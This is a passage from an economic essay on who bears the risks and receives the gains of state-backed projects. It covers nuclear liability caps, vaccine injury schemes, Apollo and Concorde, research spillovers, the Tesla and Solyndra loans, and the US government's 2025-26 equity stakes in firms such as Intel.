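The government still provides the protection itself for its own contractors. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Indemnification of DOE Contractors* instructs officials to charge no fee for the indemnity and normally not to let contractors buy their own insurance. The indemnity also covers suppliers, but it excludes compensation claims by employees hurt at the site, who must use ordinary workers' compensation.

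Critics call the liability cap a hidden subsidy, since nuclear firms do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of such an accident, which nobody knows well. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, $84 billion more than the cap. If the chance is one in 100,000 per reactor per year, the missing insurance is worth $840,000 per reactor per year, or about a hundredth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour a large reactor sells. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth $8.4 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, close to the lower figure.

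Defenders reply that without the Act there would have been no industry. That can be true even if the average cost of the risk is trivial, because a company may still refuse a one-in-100,000 chance of ruin, just as the owner with £100 million refused a good bet. When opponents of two power stations in the Carolinas challenged the Act in the Supreme Court in 1978, they had to show, to bring the case, that the stations would probably not be built without it. The Court accepted this and upheld the Act's cap on liability.

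Defenders also say the Act helps victims, because companies must give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident and money is already available. After Three Mile Island, insurers began paying evacuated families within days. Unlimited liability does not guarantee payment either. Japanese law set no cap on the liability of the Fukushima power station's owner, but the 2011 disaster cost more than the company could pay, and the state had to lend it the money and take control of it.

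These are good arguments for insurance and for limiting what a company owes, but they do not justify leaving the rest of the loss with the neighbours. The government could keep that limit and promise to cover everything above it, which would spread the remaining loss over all taxpayers.

### Vaccine makers

Governments have given vaccine makers stronger protection from liability than they have given reactor owners. In 1976 American insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine, so Congress made the government the defendant in their place. About 45 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, but some recipients developed a form of paralysis, and the government paid out about $90 million.

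A 1986 law sends families harmed by routine childhood vaccines to a fund financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. They do not have to show that the manufacturer was at fault, and the fund has paid about $5 billion. A 2005 emergency law covered the vaccines bought under Operation Warp Speed. It bars nearly all lawsuits unless the company deliberately did wrong. People have one year to claim under its compensation scheme and cannot appeal to a court. By 2025 the scheme had received more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments and had paid a few dozen.

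Many of those claims may have had nothing to do with the vaccine, so the low number does not prove that the scheme was unfair. Still, both laws free the manufacturer from risk, but only the first makes it reasonably easy for an injured person to be paid. The public benefit of a vaccination campaign is a reason to be more generous to the few people it hurts, since they took part of the risk on everyone else's behalf.

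### The fire on the launch pad

Apollo's astronauts had volunteered, most had been test pilots, and they knew the spacecraft well, so they were not third parties. NASA's design target was a 99.9 per cent chance of bringing a crew home. Neil Armstrong later said that he had put his own chance of a safe return at 90 per cent, and of a landing at 50 per cent. Over the seven missions that set out to land, Armstrong's figure implies a 52 per cent chance of losing at least one crew, and NASA's implies less than 1 per cent. All seven crews returned, though Apollo 13's nearly did not, and seven flights are too few to show which figure was more accurate.

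Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire on the ground on 27 January 1967 while rehearsing a countdown in a sealed Apollo capsule. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket beneath them had no fuel. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which materials such as nylon burn fiercely. When the fire started, the rising pressure held the inward-opening hatch shut. Even in good conditions the crew needed at least 90 seconds to open it, and they lost consciousness well before that.

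Grissom had said that the conquest of space was "worth the risk of life", but he was thinking of flight. The astronauts could not have accepted the danger of the Apollo 1 launch rehearsal, in which he died, because NASA's managers had not recognised it themselves. After the fire, engineers replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and mixed nitrogen into the cabin's oxygen on the launch pad.

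The three astronauts killed in the Apollo 1 fire were all military officers, so their families could not sue the government over deaths in service. Grissom's widow sued the contractor, North American, and settled in 1972 for $350,000.

### Noise under Concorde

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a bang. At Concorde's height, the bang reaches a strip about 50 miles wide along the whole supersonic part of the route. At the average population density of the time, about 7 million people would have heard a flight across the United States carrying about 100 passengers. Compensating each of those people with one cent for the noise would have cost $700 per passenger.

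For six months in 1964, the US Federal Aviation Agency tested public tolerance of sonic booms by having military aircraft make 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City. By the end, 27 per cent of residents said they could not learn to live with them. The agency rejected most claims for cracked plaster and broken windows. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, and other countries imposed similar limits. These bans protected people under the routes but moved the cost back to British and French taxpayers, because Concorde was harder to sell when it could fly at supersonic speed only over the ocean.

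Concorde still disturbed people living near airports, because it was about twice as loud at take-off as the older Boeing 707. New York's airport authority barred it in 1976, and the airlines could not land there until late 1977, after winning in court. No such body defended people near Heathrow. Since 1920 British law has prevented householders from suing over noise from aircraft that fly at a reasonable height and follow the rules. The same law makes the aircraft's owner pay for physical damage on the ground, such as a broken window, without proof of negligence, but residents could recover nothing for years of interrupted sleep.

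French law also holds an airline responsible for harm its aircraft cause to people on the ground. When an Air France Concorde crashed at Gonesse in July 2000, it killed four people at a hotel as well as the 109 on board, and the hotel victims' families did not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

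## Who receives the gains

Taxpayers carried most of the risk in all three programmes, and their share of the gains depended largely on who owned the results. Britain had claims on Concorde's sales and on British Airways' surplus from flying it, but these turned out to be worth very little.

### What the programmes left behind

The US government owned nearly everything the Manhattan Project built, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants and laboratories in January 1947. The Army had filed secret patent applications on bombs and reactors, mainly so that nobody else could claim the inventions, and a 1946 law ruled out private patents on making bomb fuel. Until the 1970s the government's diffusion plants produced almost all the enriched uranium that Western power stations used. The government sold that business in a share offering in 1998. It remained responsible for the waste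 in Hanford's tanks.

Firms gained experience more than property. General Electric took over Hanford when DuPont left, and Westinghouse built the Navy's first submarine reactor. Both later sold nuclear power stations, using skills they had acquired largely at public expense.

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), a draft economic study of the space race, suggests that NASA also kept most of the patents its contractors produced. The armed forces usually let contractors own theirs. But patents were a small part of what Apollo's suppliers gained. In the early 1960s the spacecraft's guidance computer used more than half of the integrated circuits made in the United States. Texas Instruments and Fairchild had invented the chip in 1958 and 1959 with their own money. NASA's orders supported the young industry while chips were still too expensive for most other buyers, and the chip makers kept the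 later profits.

Concorde's legacy is easiest to see in the airliners of Airbus, the European manufacturer. Concorde used electrical signals to operate its control surfaces and had carbon brakes, and both later became standard on Airbus aircraft. French and British engineers also learned to design an aircraft together. But Concorde competed with Airbus for engineers and money, and one lesson the Airbus partners took from it was to avoid putting two equal firms in charge.

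Kelsey describes a 1971 British study that looked for wider benefits while Concorde was still being developed. The Centre for the Study of Industrial Innovation surveyed the firms supplying Concorde and a new high-speed train. For most of the Concorde firms, the work was straightforward and involved no great technical novelty. The centre concluded that the evidence for spin-off was too weak to justify large projects. The survey came five years before the first passenger flight, so it could have missed later benefits, but suppliers who wanted the project to continue had good reason to mention any they knew of.

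### Space contracts and local factories

Apollo's effect on the economy is hard to measure because NASA chose strong firms as contractors, and they might have grown faster than other companies even without its contracts.

Kantor and Whalley identified which industries in which counties already had the skills needed for space technology before NASA existed, without relying on NASA's own choices. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies that reaching space required, then searched American patents from before 1958 for similar work. They then compared those industries with others, before and after the space race began, using manufacturing records from 1947 to 1992.

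In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview, the two economists said the firms that received the money grew by 35 to 50 per cent in employment, capital and output but did not become noticeably more productive. Neither other industries in the same county nor neighbouring counties gained measurably. The effects were no larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, although they should have grown if firms had needed time to learn a new technology.

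Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents, a ratio economists call the fiscal multiplier. Florida State University (2026), Kantor's employer, puts the usual figure for government spending at 60 to 80 cents. NASA received a full dollar's worth of work for each dollar, so some of that work presumably displaced other production or went to suppliers elsewhere.

The 2023 draft put the multiplier at 1.6, close to the 1.8 that the economists then took as typical. The published figure is four-fifths lower, which is reason for some caution. But neither version found that Apollo stimulated the economy more than ordinary spending does, and the published abstract of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) describes the effects as "only modest".

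The study covers manufacturing contractors and leaves out NASA's laboratories, its grants to universities and any benefit abroad. *Space exploration and economic growth* (Corrado et al., 2023) estimates effects on the whole American economy. It finds that space activity had much larger effects in its early decades than later, when it raised GDP by about 0.9 per cent over 20 years. This approach can capture benefits that spread across the country, but it makes NASA's influence harder to separate from everything else that happened in the 1960s.

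### Wartime research and later invention

Research funded during the Second World War had more encouraging results. Between 1940 and 1945, Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with universities and firms for work on radar, penicillin, rockets and other technologies, at a cost of over $9 billion in 2022 prices. The office also paid for early uranium research, but the Army paid for the bomb factories, so these results mostly reflect wartime research other than the atomic bomb.

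*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) matches the wartime contracts of the Office of Scientific Research and Development to patents filed from 1930 to 1970. It divides the country into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and measures how much of a cluster's patenting in the 1940s the office had funded. Before the war, patenting in the clusters that later received money followed the same trend as in the others. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the radar laboratory, electronics patents in 1960 were ten times their pre-war level.

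New firms and inventors had moved in, and neither the wartime contractors' later patents nor further government funding in the same places accounted for this growth. Some places might have drawn inventors from others, so Gross and Sampat also compared countries. In the most heavily funded technologies, patenting in the United States grew over 50 per cent more than in Britain and France.

Kantor thinks the space race had small spillovers because it combined existing ideas to reach a particular goal and added little basic knowledge. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the wartime research was also mostly applied. Gross and Sampat attribute the wartime spillovers to laboratories that brought together scientists, manufacturers and the people who would use the equipment. Apollo's spending was also much more concentrated, with 89 per cent of the money paid to contractors going to two industries.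 The two studies also measure different outcomes, and a county can file many more patents without its factories becoming more productive.

Estimates for public research as a whole are higher still. In a 2023 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens classified the large changes in research funding that Congress had voted since the war and tracked productivity afterwards. They estimated the return on non-defence research at 150 to 300 per cent, meaning that each dollar added to the stock of research raised business output by $1.50 to $3 a year. They found no comparable gain from defence research.

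### A large gain and a bad project

Spillovers are hard to trace because they also affect the places researchers use for comparison. Suppose output grows by 30 per cent in counties with space contracts and 20 per cent elsewhere. A study comparing the two would estimate NASA's effect at ten points. But if NASA's discoveries had added five points to growth elsewhere, the true effect would be 15 points in the space counties and five in the rest. If the other counties had instead lost five points because their engineers left for space work, the study would have exaggerated the benefit to the country.

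If an invention is worth $10 billion a year and a government programme brought it forward by two years, the programme should be credited with $20 billion, however many decades people go on using the invention. Apollo probably brought the chip forward in this way, since the Air Force was buying chips for its missiles at the same time as NASA.

Even a benefit that can be confidently traced to a project may not justify it. Suppose an aircraft costs £1 billion to develop, earns £300 million from sales and produces £900 million of benefits for other industries. The total of £1.2 billion exceeds the cost, but if the same engineers could have produced £1.5 billion of benefits in other research at the same cost, the country is £300 million worse off for having built the aircraft.

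Britain had few engineers to spare. In 1962, the year of the Concorde treaty, the Atomic Energy Authority and the Ministry of Aviation received almost half of the civil research budget reproduced by Kelsey, about three times as much as the universities and learned societies. The Medical Research Council received 4 per cent. High average returns to public research are therefore as much an argument against Concorde as for it, since they measure the returns Britain gave up on other research.

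### The entrepreneurial state

Senator Harley Kilgore complained during the war that many research contracts let firms keep the patents, which turned publicly funded work into private property. The economist Mariana Mazzucato has made the best-known modern version of this complaint. *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) argues that governments do more than correct market failures, because they often make the early and most uncertain investments, and private investors follow once the worst uncertainty has passed. Her favourite example is the iPhone, which depends on the internet, satellite navigation and touch screens. Public money, much of it military, supported the early work on all three.

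Mazzucato argues that taxpayers pay for the failures while firms keep the profits from the successes. She wants the state to hold shares or collect royalties, and to put the income into the next round of projects. The state could also attach conditions to its help, such as fair prices or a promise to reinvest profits.

Many economists reply that the state already receives a share through taxes. The current American tax on profits, 21 per cent, works much like a non-voting shareholding of the same size that the government doesn't have to buy. Mazzucato answers that large companies are good at avoiding tax, and that tax rates were far higher when Washington was paying for the space race. Tesla, which once borrowed from the government, paid no federal income tax on its American profits for 2024, according to the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy. Firms that never received any help are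 also taxed at the same rate, so the tax does not charge for the particular risk that taxpayers took.

In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi reject the idea that the state acts as an entrepreneur. They object that Mazzucato's examples are successes picked in hindsight, and that the state often had no commercial product in mind. The Pentagon, for example, wanted navigation for its forces. Others worked out that people would pay for a telephone that could give directions, and risked their own money on it. In their view the state was an important customer, but an entrepreneur looks for what people want and loses money when wrong.

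Mazzucato replies that failures are part of her case. A venture capital fund expects most of its investments to fail and covers the losses with the few that succeed, and she thinks the state should be able to do the same. She also denies that public bodies only placed orders, since some of them financed small firms and chose which lines of research to pursue. Whether or not the state counts as an "entrepreneur", it takes on demand risk when it orders a product before anyone else wants it, as NASA did with chips, and it can reasonably ask for something in return. But the critics are right about selection, and any assessment of the public portfolio should include failures such as Concorde as well as successes.

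Kelsey objects that the argument generalises from one unusual country. The United States accounted for 69 per cent of the world's research spending in 1960. Britain's Atomic Energy Authority had much of what Mazzucato admires in NASA, including generous funding, freedom from close political control and an inspiring purpose, yet no other country bought its gas-cooled reactor. Kelsey thinks the outcomes differed because NASA was racing the Soviet Union, while Britain was trying to beat the United States. He acknowledges that Mazzucato does not think the Moon programme is a model for every problem. She has also pointed to smaller countries, such as Finland, whose public innovation fund backed the phone maker Nokia. This fairly answers the claim that only a superpower can do this, though it is another example of success.

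People who debate whether the public should be rewarded through taxes or shares could pay more attention to customers. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, and that nearly all the rest had gone to consumers through better and cheaper products. If so, most of the public's reward comes through neither taxes nor shares. But it depends on what people buy, so a taxpayer who never flies gets nothing from a better aircraft.

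The US government paid Moderna to develop its COVID-19 vaccine, and government scientists had helped to design the protein it used. Moderna made a profit of about $12 billion in 2021. It later paid $400 million for a licence to the government's technique, but the public's main return was the protection the vaccine gave.

### Tesla and Solyndra

A government that lends to risky firms can easily lose money even if most of them repay. If a borrower has a one in five chance of failing and repaying nothing, the lender has to charge 25 per cent interest to break even. Young firms cannot afford that, and governments rarely charge it.

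In 2009 the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a Californian company that made tube-shaped solar panels. The price of ordinary panels then collapsed, Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers lost about $528 million. In January 2010 the department lent Tesla $465 million at less than 4 per cent. Tesla repaid the loan with interest in May 2013, nine years early, and its shareholders kept the remaining gains.

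The government had negotiated the right to buy Tesla shares later, though Mazzucato asks why it had not taken shares. Its warrants covered about 3.1 million shares at a fixed price of $7.54 each. The department wanted them to encourage early repayment, so they lapsed when Tesla cleared its debt. The shares traded at about $87 that day, and the warrants would have been worth roughly $250 million, or half the Solyndra loss. Within a year they would have covered all of it. They would have been worth about $7 billion if they had lasted until their original expiry date in December 2022.

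The Tesla loan is the strongest evidence for Mazzucato's remedy, but it looks stronger in hindsight because Tesla became the most valuable car maker in the world. Warrants in Fisker, another electric car company that borrowed from the same programme and failed, would have been worth nothing. Asking for shares may also leave the state with weaker applicants, because firms that expect to do well would rather borrow elsewhere than give up part of their future profits. Tesla probably had few other places to borrow in 2010, and a government can demand more from a firm in that position.

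The programme as a whole did better than its worst loan. By late 2014 the department had lost about $780 million on failed loans and collected $810 million in interest. The difference was not a true profit, because the Treasury had borrowed the money and carried the risk of more failures.

### Washington buys shares

In the mid-1930s, a federal agency set up to rescue banks owned stakes in about half of them, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. From the 1950s until 2025, the US government normally bought company shares only in temporary bailouts.

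In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million shares in the chip maker Intel, just under 10 per cent of the company, in return for $8.9 billion of grants that Intel had already been awarded. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the terms, drawing on Intel's filings. The government has no seat on the board and has agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It received about two-thirds of the shares at once, and the rest depend on Intel's progress in a Pentagon chip programme. In exchange, the government gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant and its right to a share of certain profits.

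The government already had a claim on Intel's success and exchanged it for shares, which are simpler to value and may pay far more. But a right to reclaim a grant protects the subsidy's purpose of getting factories built, while a shareholder can profit even if Intel builds them elsewhere.

The value of the stake has moved a great deal, as Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, shows:

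| Date | Share price | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $20.47 (price paid) | $8.9 billion |
| 22 June 2026 | $140.94 | $61 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24 billion |

The paper gain in November was $15.5 billion, about $45 for each American, after falling by roughly $110 each in less than five months. A state can absorb such swings more easily than a family can, but the shares fell along with those of other chip makers, and spreading that kind of risk among taxpayers does not remove it. The gain did not come from any special skill in Washington. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also bought Intel shares, at $23.28 in a deal that closed in December 2025, and in November its holding was worth about 2.4 times what it paid.

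Taxpayers have received no cash from the federal stake in Intel, which suspended its dividend in 2024. Federal budget rules treat a purchase of shares as money spent, so the gain appears in no budget document, as Roytburg notes.

Other deals came before and after. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) counts 37 announced deals worth $27.6 billion by the end of July 2026. By 1 December the government held stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). The terms vary widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* describes the arrangements with MP Materials and U.S. Steel, and the Washington Examiner's *List* describes those with Vulcan Elements.

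| Company | What the government gave | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel, June 2025 | Approval of its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel | A "golden share" with a veto over major decisions |
| MP Materials (rare-earth magnets), July 2025 | $400 million, and a promise to buy all its magnets for ten years above a minimum price | Shares |
| Vulcan Elements (rare-earth magnets), November 2025 | A $620 million loan and $50 million in federal incentives | $50 million in shares, plus warrants |

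The Vulcan deal attaches warrants to a risky loan, which is close to what Mazzucato wanted the government to do with Tesla. Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake* reports that the Energy Department has done something similar by renegotiating older loans. The MP Materials deal is harder to judge because the government promised to buy the company's magnets at a minimum price. That promise removed most of the company's demand risk, which should raise the value of its shares, so any gain taxpayers make on them will come partly from their own promised payments.

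Ownership also gives the government conflicting interests. It regulates Intel, buys from it and sets trade rules for its competitors, and now it also profits when Intel's share price rises. Accounts in President Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust managed by Trump's children holds the assets. Shareholder Richard Paisner is suing Intel's board and the Commerce Department over the government's stake. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reports that filings in the case suggest the company had little choice.

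There is less supervision now than during the 2008 bank rescue, when Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel. Four departments and agencies hold the new stakes, and no public record lists them all. Of the four, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own shares, under a 2018 law that Congress wrote for projects in developing countries.

CBS News also described a report that Trump had raised the idea of investing in Nvidia. Mazzucato's argument would not support such a purchase, since it concerns risks that private investors refuse to take. Nvidia can raise as much money as it needs, so taxpayers would be buying shares in an already successful company at the market price and bearing the risk that the price falls.
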